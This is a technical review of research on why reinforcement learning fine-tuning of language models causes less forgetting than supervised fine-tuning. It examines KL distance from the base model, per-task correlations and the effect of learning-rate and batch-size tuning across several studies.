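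*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a simple policy trained by REINFORCE or GRPO, with no KL penalty and small enough steps, collapses onto a single answer with probability 1. If two correct answers start out equally likely, random sampling decides which one survives, so two runs with the same training setup could end with different answers.

Natural gradient ascent is one of two changes that would restore the theorem's conclusion in these simple models. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the model's probabilities rather than its logits. For a softmax, it adds R(y) − J to each logit. The logits of all correct answers then rise by the same amount, so their probabilities keep their original ratios. Language models aren't normally trained this way. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used AdamW, a standard optimiser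 that scales each weight's update separately.

The other change is a small distance penalty. Cheng and colleagues prove that the policy reached at convergence keeps the starting model's ratios among the surviving strategies, in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. The proof assumes a linear softmax policy and training prompts whose features don't overlap. It also applies only at convergence, and a real run with a very weak penalty may stop long before the original ratios return.

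A weaker claim may still be enough to explain the measured gap. RL builds on answers that the starting model finds fairly likely, while SFT examples may use unlikely ones. Always saying 4 is the closest solution that uses a single answer, though not the closest overall, and it is much closer than always saying 0. But some forms of SFT would end up closer than RL. For example, training on examples that use the even digits equally often would give a distance of 1.03, compared with 1.20 for RL.

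### Choosing among existing answers

Some direct evidence suggests that RL in real language models mostly selects from what the models can already do. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two strategies for solving arithmetic puzzles with disguised numbers. One strategy works forwards through the steps, the other backwards from the result, and each suits one of two types of puzzle. They trained some models on only one strategy and others on a random mixture of both.

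After GRPO training on longer puzzles, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50 per cent. Models that knew both strategies reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because they learned which strategy to use for each type of puzzle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear. Choosing one of two equally likely strategies adds only ln 2 to KL(π‖π0), so RL could produce a large gain in accuracy from such a small change. However, these runs included a distance penalty.

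The evidence from a larger model is less clear. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base, and another 16 from the same model after RL on maths, then grouped the answers by reasoning strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. That is consistent with a collapse onto likely strategies, but also with the KL-minimal policy, which would drop strategies that fail.

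About 13 per cent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the 16 earlier answers to the same question. RL may not have invented those strategies, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44 per cent of the time.

### The theorem and the measurements use different distances

The theorem concerns KL(π‖π0), but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(π0‖π) predicted forgetting better, and Chen and colleagues also report KL(π0‖π). The two distances behave very differently near perfect accuracy. Every policy in the first table has an infinite KL(π0‖π), because it gives no probability to the odd digits, which the starting model chose half the time. By this measure, the policy that always says 0 is no farther away than the one from rejection sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues also define the ideal SFT labels as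 those that minimise KL(π0‖q) among fully accurate policies, but this cannot select one here because all the candidates are infinitely far away.

A softmax never gives an answer exactly zero probability, so measured values stay finite. The table below compares three models. Each is right 99 per cent of the time and spreads its errors equally over the odd digits. The second model gives each even digit other than 4 one ten-thousandth of its correct answers. The third keeps the starting model's pattern but swaps the shares of 0 and 4.

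| Model | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original ratios | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Almost always says 4 | 1.14 | 2.84 |
| Swaps 0 and 4 | 1.52 | 2.06 |

At any accuracy below 100 per cent, the model that keeps the original ratios is closest to the starting model in both directions of KL. If RL did reach the KL-minimal policy, the choice of direction would hardly matter. But the order of the other two models depends on the direction. Under KL(π0‖π), the model that almost always answers 4 is farthest away because it almost never gives some answers that the starting model gave.

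That is also the kind of model that ordinary gradient ascent produces. An RL model that has settled on one likely way of answering could therefore be close to the base model by the theorem's measure but far from it by the one researchers usually report. The low values of KL(π0‖π) found in experiments after GRPO are separate evidence, because the theorem doesn't imply them.

### Old and new knowledge as two peaks

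Chen and colleagues explain the gap differently. They treat SFT as minimising KL(π*‖π) and RL as minimising KL(π‖π*), where π* is an ideal policy. The SFT objective heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs that are common under π*, so it is called mode-covering. The RL objective is called mode-seeking because a model can do fairly well by matching one peak of π* and ignoring the others. The usual view is that RL should therefore forget more, since it could abandon the peak that represents old knowledge.

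To see why the opposite happens, they simulated training with bell curves on a number line. The ideal policy has an "old" peak at −3, with 75 per cent of the probability, and a "new" peak at 3.5, with the other 25 per cent. They measured learning as the increase in the model's overlap with the new peak, and forgetting as the decrease in its overlap with the old one, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model first had a single peak, close to the old one. When learning reached 0.9, forgetting was 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the RL objective. A model with one peak can only learn by moving or stretching it, and SFT stretched it enough to keep slightly more of the old knowledge. The usual view is therefore right in this case.

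Chen and colleagues then gave the model two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. This time SFT caused 0.12 of forgetting for the same amount of learning, while RL left the old peak largely intact. RL moved the spare peak to the new target. SFT stretched the spare peak and then took probability from the old peak to cover the target. They argue that real language models are more like this second case because they already produce many kinds of text. This is plausible, but they built it into the simulation as an assumption.

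RL also began to forget when the new task was farther away. In runs with the spare peak four to six units from its target, instead of three, RL forgot more as the gap grew. This agrees with the −ln π0(S) formula, in which the minimum distance from the starting model rises as that model's chance of success falls.

The two-peak comparison depends partly on the learning rates. SFT reached the target with a rate of 0.15 and RL with 0.01, a rate at which SFT failed to learn the new peak. The paper is also inconsistent about the target, which it defines as both peaks together but elsewhere describes as only the new peak for both objectives. It draws the SFT samples from the new peak alone. If the RL objective did include the old peak, RL had information about the old task that SFT lacked. RL has this kind of information only with a distance penalty, so the simulation is a weaker guide to runs without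 one.

### Testing the differences one at a time

RL usually differs from SFT in several ways at once. It trains on the model's own answers, it can make wrong answers less likely, it weights answers by their advantage, and it often includes a distance penalty. The experiments that separate these differences support the on-policy explanation better than the theory does.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on their chemistry task:

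| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers from another source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is a form of RL that gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own latest correct answers. SimPO trains a model to make a correct answer more probable than a wrong one. Here, another model supplied the wrong answers.

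1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, in both forgetting and distance. If training on wrong answers protected the model, SimPO should have behaved more like GRPO. The test isn't conclusive, since another model's mistakes may be less useful for training than the model's own, and the test covers only one task and one 3B model.

The agreement between 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO is less informative than it seems. Subtracting the same number from every answer's weight doesn't change the average update, because the extra terms cancel out when averaged over the model's own answers. 1–0 REINFORCE never trains on an odd digit, but odd digits still become less likely because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The two methods differ mainly in how noisy their updates are, so we should expect them to produce similar models.

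Chen and colleagues tested the penalty and the advantage separately. Removing the penalty left GRPO's gains and forgetting mostly unchanged. In the simple models above, however, a penalty affects which correct answers survive, which an accuracy test can't detect.

To test the effect of GRPO's advantage term, they replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the same as 1–0 REINFORCE, apart from any distance penalty, so the test extends Shenfeld and colleagues' result to larger models and other tasks. REINFORCE mostly learned less than GRPO, which could by itself reduce forgetting. But that can't explain the Countdown result for Qwen 7B, where REINFORCE matched SFT's gain without the forgetting.

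Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's correct answers, which is the same filtering that defines the KL-minimal policy. A model that learned the filtered distribution perfectly would therefore be as close to the base as a fully accurate model can be. Yet in both small models whose distance from the base they measured, Self-SFT led to a larger distance and more forgetting than GRPO on every task.

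A likely reason is that the model saw too few answers to learn the distribution. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, kept the correct ones and trained on them twice. A model can learn to reproduce those particular texts, which is equivalent to always saying 4. Suppose it learns to always give one 200-token answer, to which the starting model assigned an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. Even though the starting model wrote that answer, KL(π‖π0) is then 200 × 0.3 = 60.

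RL samples new answers throughout training and stops learning from a prompt once every sampled answer is correct, while SFT on a fixed dataset keeps making the same texts more likely. Chen and colleagues also found that sampling a new set of answers before each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. Staying close to the base model may therefore depend more on whether the model keeps generating new answers during training than on where the training answers came from.

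### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, in which RL forgets less because its updates are gentler. They define the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the earlier tasks. F measures how strongly a change to the weights would affect the model's answers on those tasks, so an update is risky if it is large in a direction that matters to them. Under some technical assumptions, they derive

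average risk of an RL update = variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update + an error term.

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model's success rate is p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time, then falls to 0.09 when it is right 90 per cent of the time and to zero when it is always right. RL would then make its largest changes on prompts the model gets right about half the time, and make none on prompts it always gets right.

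However, the formula doesn't describe GRPO, the main algorithm in Lai and colleagues' experiments. The formula assumes that an answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance. If the variance protected old abilities, GRPO should have forgotten more than RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others and skips the division. Over the sequence of seven tasks, GRPO lost 2.3 points and RLOO lost 2.1. ReMax, which also skips the division, lost 3.8. These are single runs, but they give no sign that the variance protected old abilities.

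Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison also counts against this explanation, although they describe the explanation as a claim about negative examples, which the formula is not. Their version of GRPO skips the division, so the formula applies to it. 1–0 REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, so by the same reasoning its risk would be proportional to p instead of p(1 − p), which is ten times as high at 90 per cent accuracy. Yet the two methods caused similar forgetting. However, the researchers chose the best runs from several learning rates, and a lower rate for 1–0 REINFORCE could have offset some of the extra risk.

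A simpler way to make an update gentler is to lower the learning rate. The risk depends on the square of the update, so halving the step cuts the risk to a quarter. In Lai and colleagues' own experiments, SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL. If gentler updates account for much of RL's advantage, SFT with smaller steps should forget less too. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT did forget less when they cut its learning rate to a tenth, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

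## Whether distance and forgetting are one sign or two

RL models in these studies usually stay closer to the starting model than SFT models do, and they also forget less. If forgetting simply follows from distance, these two differences count as one piece of evidence about a model's training rather than two.

Write d for a model's distance and f for its forgetting. To judge whether RL or SFT produced the model, we compare how probable its measurements are under each method:

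P(d, f | RL) / P(d, f | SFT) = [P(d | RL) / P(d | SFT)] × [P(f | d, RL) / P(f | d, SFT)].

The ratio for d alone is the evidence from distance, and the last ratio is what forgetting adds. If models at a given distance forget the same amount whichever method trained them, the last ratio is 1, and forgetting is useful only as a check on a noisy estimate of distance. If the amount they forget at that distance depends on the method, forgetting adds evidence, but either measurement can mislead on its own.

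A correlation across a mixed group of models can't show whether distance and forgetting are one sign or two. Across all adults, taller people tend to have shorter hair, because men tend to be taller and wear their hair shorter. Among men alone, height may be unrelated to hair length, and someone guessing a person's sex would then benefit from knowing both. Similarly, the test here is whether distance predicts forgetting among models trained with the same method.

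### The evidence for a single curve

The strongest evidence that forgetting follows distance comes from ParityMNIST, the task behind the even-digit example in the last section. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small three-layer network with ten outputs on two tasks together, using 500 images for each. In the digit task, each training label was picked at random from the digits with the right parity. In FashionMNIST, the other task, the network classified items of clothing. An extra input of +1 or −1 indicated the task. The researchers then trained the network further on parity alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing.

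The design lets distance vary without changing accuracy. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 at random for odd ones. If the starting network were always right and used the five correct digits equally, perfect training on the single labels would give a KL(π‖π0) of ln 5, or 1.61, and perfect training on the pairs would give ln 2.5, or 0.92. A network that kept using all five equally would have a distance of zero.

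Shenfeld and colleagues trained models using SFT on each set of labels, GRPO, and GRPO plus a distance penalty, at 15 learning rates. Including checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 models per method. The two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when they plotted forgetting against KL(π0‖π), the RL and SFT models all fell on one curve. SFT on labels chosen to keep KL as low as possible caused even less forgetting than RL.

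They then tried other predictors of forgetting. The table gives the R² of each, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| Predictor in ParityMNIST | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, L2, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
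| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L2 is based on their squares. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a change to a weight matrix can stretch an input. Activations are the network's internal values. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it can't exceed 1, whereas KL(π0‖π) can grow without limit as a model gives less probability to answers it used to give.

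The 500 models per method are not independent, since they come from about 60 training settings with several checkpoints each. Distance and forgetting both start at zero and tend to grow during training, which would produce some correlation anyway. But weight change also starts at zero and predicts forgetting much less well, so shared growth alone can't explain an R² of 0.96.

A better reason for caution is that both tasks use the same ten outputs. Training the network to answer 0 or 1 to every digit may directly make it favour those two outputs for clothing as well. A language model also uses one vocabulary for all its tasks, but those tasks differ in many more ways than a single input of +1 or −1, so distance and forgetting could be less closely related.

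The link between distance and forgetting appears looser in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, for which they report an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors around the curve average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that they are only noise.

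Later papers often build on the link. *TMS* (2026), which introduces a form of SFT meant to resemble on-policy training, reports that models farther from the base consistently forget more. The SFT variants it tests move far from the base and forget a lot, while GRPO and the new method stay close and forget little. This is the pattern in the height-and-hair example, and it could appear even if distance did not predict forgetting within either cluster.

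*GFT* (2026), which introduces another fine-tuning method, uses KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that KL and forgetting are linked among models with equal success on the new task, and derives further results about forgetting from that assumption. Neither use is new evidence for the link. A low KL and a forgetting estimate derived from it count as only one sign of RL, because both come from the same measurement.

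### Models that don't fit the curve

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting across the 18 small models whose distances and losses appear in the second section. A straight line therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For example, GRPO on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while SFT on IFEval moved it by 61.1 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 26.2 points.

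Part of the problem is that this correlation pools tasks whose KL values have very different scales. A fairer comparison, using the published figures, takes the logarithm of KL and measures each model against the average for its own starting model and task. This raises the correlation to about 0.80.

But nearly all of that correlation comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. Without GRPO, the correlation is about zero. In four of the six pairs of SFT and Self-SFT models, the one farther from the base forgot less. For example, Qwen moved 896.1 from the base and lost 19.5 points when trained on Countdown with Self-SFT, while it moved 846.6 and lost 29.5 points with SFT.

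If this held generally, distance and forgetting would be separate evidence, since each differs between RL and SFT but neither predicts the other within SFT. Six pairs are too few to establish that, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. Still, forgetting separates the methods in this group, since every GRPO model lost at most 1.6 points and every SFT model lost at least 3.0. Distance doesn't separate them, because the KL values of the two groups overlap widely. The forgetting cut-off doesn't carry over to larger models, as the 8B Llama lost 3.4 points on IFEval after GRPO, and it may not hold for gentler SFT settings.

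Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, also looked for the link without any RL models in the comparison. They taught models new facts from synthetic news stories or biomedical documents, using ordinary fine-tuning and several variants meant to reduce forgetting. They then correlated each model's KL from the starting model with its losses on instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics:

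| Starting model | Documents | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six models, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less for KL to predict. These results therefore don't refute the link, but they don't support the idea that KL reliably ranks supervised models by how much they forget.

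The most direct exception comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, where the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model than the SFT model, yet did better on old tasks. The paper suggests that RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits. If the result is right, judging by forgetting would correctly identify the RL model in this case, but judging by distance would not.

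However, the researchers made their RL model by training the SFT model further with Dr. GRPO. Its distance from the base therefore includes the effects of SFT, and the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. (The paper also describes both methods as starting with the base model's circuits intact, which doesn't fit with RL starting from the SFT model.) The researchers tested only one 3B model and give no KL values, so we can't tell whether the difference in distance was large or trivial.

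If RL did start from the SFT model, the RL model's better scores also mean that some of the performance lost in SFT came back during RL, even though the RL training covered only science questions. That would be surprising if SFT had erased the abilities, but less so if it had only made the model worse at showing them.

### How far the measurements explain the disagreement

The studies use "KL" and "forgetting" for quite different measurements:

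| Study | Prompts for KL | KL counted over | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, ParityMNIST | New task | One label | About 500 per method | R² = 0.96 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | New task | Unspecified | Dozens | R² = 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 evaluation examples | Whole answers | 18 | Correlation 0.52 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | Training data | Tokens | 6 per correlation | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |
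| *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* | Old tasks | Unspecified | 2 | RL farther from base but forgot less |

Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *Mechanistic origins* all use KL(π0‖π), so the direction of KL explains little of the difference between their results. Pooling tasks explains much more of it. When we compare Chen and colleagues' models within each task, KL accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in forgetting, close to the 71 per cent that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

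Sampling noise probably explains some of the rest. In ParityMNIST, KL can be calculated exactly from ten probabilities. For a language model, a few long answers to which the new model gives very low probability can dominate an average over 100 examples, so the order of 846.6 and 896.1 may not mean much. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the Qwen models trained on MMLU, where Self-SFT had about a third of SFT's distance (3.0 against 9.2) but lost slightly more on other tasks (14.0 points against 11.9).

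The choice of prompts matters most for the result in *Mechanistic origins*. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that KL on the new task predicts forgetting, and a measurement on old tasks can't test this directly. For old tasks there is a mathematical guarantee, which *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* derives from a standard inequality. When the score is accuracy, it amounts to

loss of accuracy on an old task ≤ √(KL/2),

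where KL covers whole answers to that task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 allows a loss of at most 10 percentage points. At a KL of 2 the limit reaches 100 points, so it rules out nothing. For a 400-token answer, that takes an average drift of only 0.005 per token.

The inequality also sets no minimum loss. A model can move far from the base by rewording all its answers without getting any more of them wrong, so an RL model could be farther from the base on old tasks but more accurate on them. There is no comparable guarantee for KL on the new task, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why large shifts there should disrupt old abilities.

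Under some definitions of forgetting, distance and forgetting are one sign. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which makes it a kind of distance and counts even a harmless rewording as forgetting. The two can be compared as separate measures only if forgetting is defined by accuracy.

### What a lower benchmark score records

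Accuracy has a problem of its own, since a score can fall just because a model has picked up the wrong answer format.

This may be partly why most of the losses that Joshi and colleagues measured were on tests with written answers. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points across three new tasks and two training methods, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. In one of their SFT settings for tool use, IFEval fell from 73.3 to 40.1 per cent and HumanEval, a programming test, from 64.0 to 47.4. MMLU fell only from 71.8 to 70.5, and WinoGrande rose from 71.0 to 73.3. TruthfulQA, which also has fixed options, was an exception, falling from 47.9 to 36.1.

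A model can do well on a multiple-choice test as long as it ranks the right option above the wrong ones. A test with written answers can also require a particular format. In Joshi and colleagues' mathematics test, for instance, the grader extracts the final answer from a box that the model has to write, so a correct solution without the box can be marked wrong.

The same benchmark can be run as either kind of test. Joshi and colleagues score MMLU by its answer options, while Chen and colleagues ask the model to reason about each question and end with "The answer is:" followed by its choice. A model that has learned to reply with a bare equation could fail the second version even if it has retained the knowledge being tested. Two studies can therefore report very different drops in MMLU score for the same model.

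Losses on written tests can still be real. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions, many of them about format, so a model that can no longer produce the requested format has lost an ability the test measures. For other subjects, Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms. If only the written score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge.

Another explanation, from Padmanabhan and colleagues, is that fine-tuning mainly damages skills the model acquired late. They compared each instruct model with the version from before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score rose from 27.4 to 49.9 per cent between the two versions, then fell to 24.5 after fine-tuning on news stories. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, rose only from 49.5 to 53.7 per cent, then fell only to 52.3.

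Across the seven tests, the earlier gain correlated with the later loss at 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three models, and at 0.56 for a fourth. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the instruct model's score enters both the gain and the loss. This explanation is also hard to separate from the one about written answers, because the skills that improved most in post-training were instruction following, mathematics and programming, which all require written answers. Under either explanation, a suite of mostly multiple-choice questions could make a badly damaged SFT model look like an RL one.

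### Hidden knowledge and lost knowledge

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) formally distinguishes losing knowledge from failing to show it. Forgetting is spurious if a model's performance on the old task has fallen but some modification would restore it. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because the modification could be teaching the model everything again. The paper's recovery test avoids this problem by retraining the model on half of the old material and testing it on the other half. If performance on the untrained half also recovers, the model must have kept that knowledge.

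Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that hidden knowledge can return even without retraining on any old material. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, then trained it further only on facts about new people. When the new answers resembled those for just one of the old groups, the model's recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and later declined slowly.

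In a simplified model, training first pushes all the representations in a shared direction that favours the new answers. This makes the old facts inaccessible but leaves the differences between their representations mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push shrinks and the old facts become accessible again. Separate changes to each fact's representation build up more slowly and cause the lasting loss.

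In their transformer trained on invented biographies, Palit and colleagues eliminated the collapse by subtracting the shared shift. They conclude that measuring accuracy at one point in training isn't enough to tell whether a fact is hidden or gone. Someone with only a finished model can measure accuracy only at that point, so the same forgetting score could come from a shallow change or a deep one.

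Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that learning a style through SFT can itself cause wrong answers. They study a simple model that gives one-token answers. Each answer has one of two meanings, and several tokens express each meaning in different styles. The SFT examples always have the right meaning but favour some styles over others, whereas the RL reward depends only on meaning.

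The model chooses the token with the highest score, so a strong preference for one style can change the meaning of its answer. Suppose every token for the right meaning scores 1.0 and every token for the wrong meaning scores 0.6, so the model answers correctly. If training on another task raises one of the wrong tokens to 1.3 and lowers the others enough to keep their average at 0.6, the model chooses the raised token and answers incorrectly.

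Liang and colleagues prove that this can make SFT forget a task the model had mastered, even when every example is correct, while RL forgets nothing. The proof requires a linear model, the same rule for what counts as correct on every task, and exact averages in place of random samples. The guaranteed forgetting also applies only for a limited period. SFT's errors eventually disappear if training continues with small enough steps.

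RL is immune only if the starting model has no preference among styles. Language models have such preferences, and RL could strengthen them, just as 4 gradually replaced the other correct answers in the digit example.

The same analysis also gives a reason why distance and forgetting may not increase together. In it, each task's prompts are points scattered around an average. If that average is zero, SFT still learns the teacher's style, which moves the model away from its starting point, but with exact averages it causes no more forgetting than RL. If the average isn't zero, learning the style can also produce errors on the old task. How much forgetting accompanies a given change in style therefore depends on the training prompts, which someone who has only the two models may not have.

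## Whether the gap survives careful tuning of supervised fine-tuning

How much an SFT model forgets also depends on its training settings. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting in the earlier comparisons came from harsh settings, and that gentler ones can teach a model nearly as much while making it forget far less. If they are right, low forgetting is weak evidence of RL, because a carefully tuned SFT model would also forget little.

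The two settings that matter most are the learning rate, which scales the size of each update to the model's weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. With a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more updates. The chemistry task has 2,674 training examples, so two passes take about 334 updates with batches of 16 but 84 with batches of 64. Learning rates here are in millionths, so a rate of 50 means 0.00005.

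### Retuning the earlier comparisons

Joshi and colleagues reran several earlier experiments, then changed only the learning rate and batch size of the SFT runs. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use. They also tried self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model trains on its own sampled answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. The scores are percentage accuracies, averaged over three seeds. IFEval and HumanEval are two of the six older tests.

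| | Tool use | Six older tests | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 |
| SFT, rate 50, batch 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 |
| SFT, rate 10, batch 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 |
| SDFT, rate 10, batch 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |

The gentler SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the older tests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who looked only at tool use would pick the harsher setting, despite its much lower score on the older tests.

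The next table compares SFT with RL on the two Llama models from Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. The original SFT runs and the GRPO runs were described earlier.

| Model and new task | Original SFT | Retuned SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
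| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The gap disappears for the 8B model on MMLU, where the retuned SFT model learned as much as the GRPO model and forgot nothing on average. GRPO keeps some advantage in the other three cases. For the 8B model on IFEval, it learned about three points more than SFT and forgot the same amount. For the 1B model on MMLU, it learned more and forgot less. For the 1B model on IFEval, SFT learned three points more but also forgot 3.6 points more.

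SFT's extra forgetting fell from 20–32 points to less than 4. The remaining gap on the 1B models is probably not noise, because the standard deviation of older-task scores across seeds was below 0.4 in those runs.

However, Joshi and colleagues searched for SFT settings that reduce forgetting but ran GRPO with only one recipe per row. Three of the four GRPO recipes included a distance penalty. The table therefore shows that an SFT model can look much like an ordinary GRPO model, but not how the two methods would compare if both were tuned with the same search.

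### The full sweep

The larger experiment compares SFT with SDFT and includes no RL. SDFT is on-policy, but it has no reward and learns from the example answers, so its results are only indirect evidence about RL.

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions. They tried seven learning rates from 5 to 100 and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64), with two passes through the data and three seeds. SDFT has an extra setting for how quickly the guiding copy follows the model, so it had 42 combinations and SFT had 21. They measured forgetting on nine kinds of older task.

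They then chose a setting for each method in two ways. One rule picks the setting with the highest gain minus forgetting, and the other looks at gain alone. Except on tool use, where the test was too small to split, they chose settings on one set of questions and reported results on another. The cells again give gain, then loss:

| New task | Method | Chosen for gain and retention | Chosen for gain alone |
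|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
| | SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 |
| | SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| | SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

On chemistry, the last 2.2 points of SFT's gain came with a further 7.1-point loss in older abilities. SDFT had a similar tradeoff on the bar exam, where a 0.1-point gain came with a 3.1-point loss. A bad choice of settings can therefore cause forgetting even when a model trains on its own answers.

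Tuning helped SFT least on the bar exam. Even at its best setting, SFT lowered the model's mathematics score from 72.3 to 52.9 per cent, while SDFT lowered it only to 70.0. Both lowered the IFEval score by about 23 points. If forgetting is limited to three points, the best SFT setting gains 7.3 points on the bar exam and the best SDFT setting gains 18.5. With a limit of two points, SFT still gains 7.3 and SDFT gains 8.6.

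It isn't clear why this task is harder to learn safely. Many test questions reword training questions, so part of the score reflects recall of particular legal points. Storing those points may require larger changes to the model than learning to choose and call a tool.

A 14B model gave similar results. SFT lost 1.3 points after chemistry, 1.6 after tool use and 5.3 after the bar exam, while SDFT lost 3.1, 2.0 and 3.0.

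A lower learning rate and smaller batches also helped when the 7B model learned chemistry first and tool use second. With a learning rate of 50 and batches of 32 in both stages of SFT, the model scored 64.3 per cent on tool use but lost much of its chemistry ability. Changing the second stage to a rate of 10 and batches of 16 preserved chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did. Lai and colleagues' sequence of seven tasks, where SFT used ten times the learning rate of RL, may therefore overstate the difference between SFT and RL.

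Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for SDFT in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained four models on tool use while testing a rival method of their own. Qwen3-8B-Base lost 4.5 points on tests of earlier abilities with SDFT and 2.8 with SFT, mainly because SDFT cut its IFEval score from 40.8 to 17.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost nothing on those tests with SDFT, but it also failed to learn the task, as its tool-use score fell from 52.6 to 35.1 per cent.

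### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues did try gentle settings. They ran SFT on language models with learning rates from 10 to 90, batch sizes from 16 to 128, and one or two passes over the data. That grid includes the setting Joshi and colleagues chose for chemistry, a learning rate of 30 with a batch size of 16. Shenfeld and colleagues still found substantial forgetting at high chemistry accuracy, even in larger models.

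The two studies may partly be describing different points on the same curve. In Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, forgetting rose quickly at high chemistry accuracy, and in Joshi and colleagues' it jumped from 1.4 to 8.5 points over the last 2.2 points of gain. SFT would therefore appear to forget a lot if judged at its highest accuracy, but only a little if judged slightly short of it.

This doesn't explain the maths results, where Shenfeld and colleagues found a sharp loss even for small gains. Joshi and colleagues didn't train on maths, so they haven't shown that tuning would help there. The example answers may also have differed between the studies.

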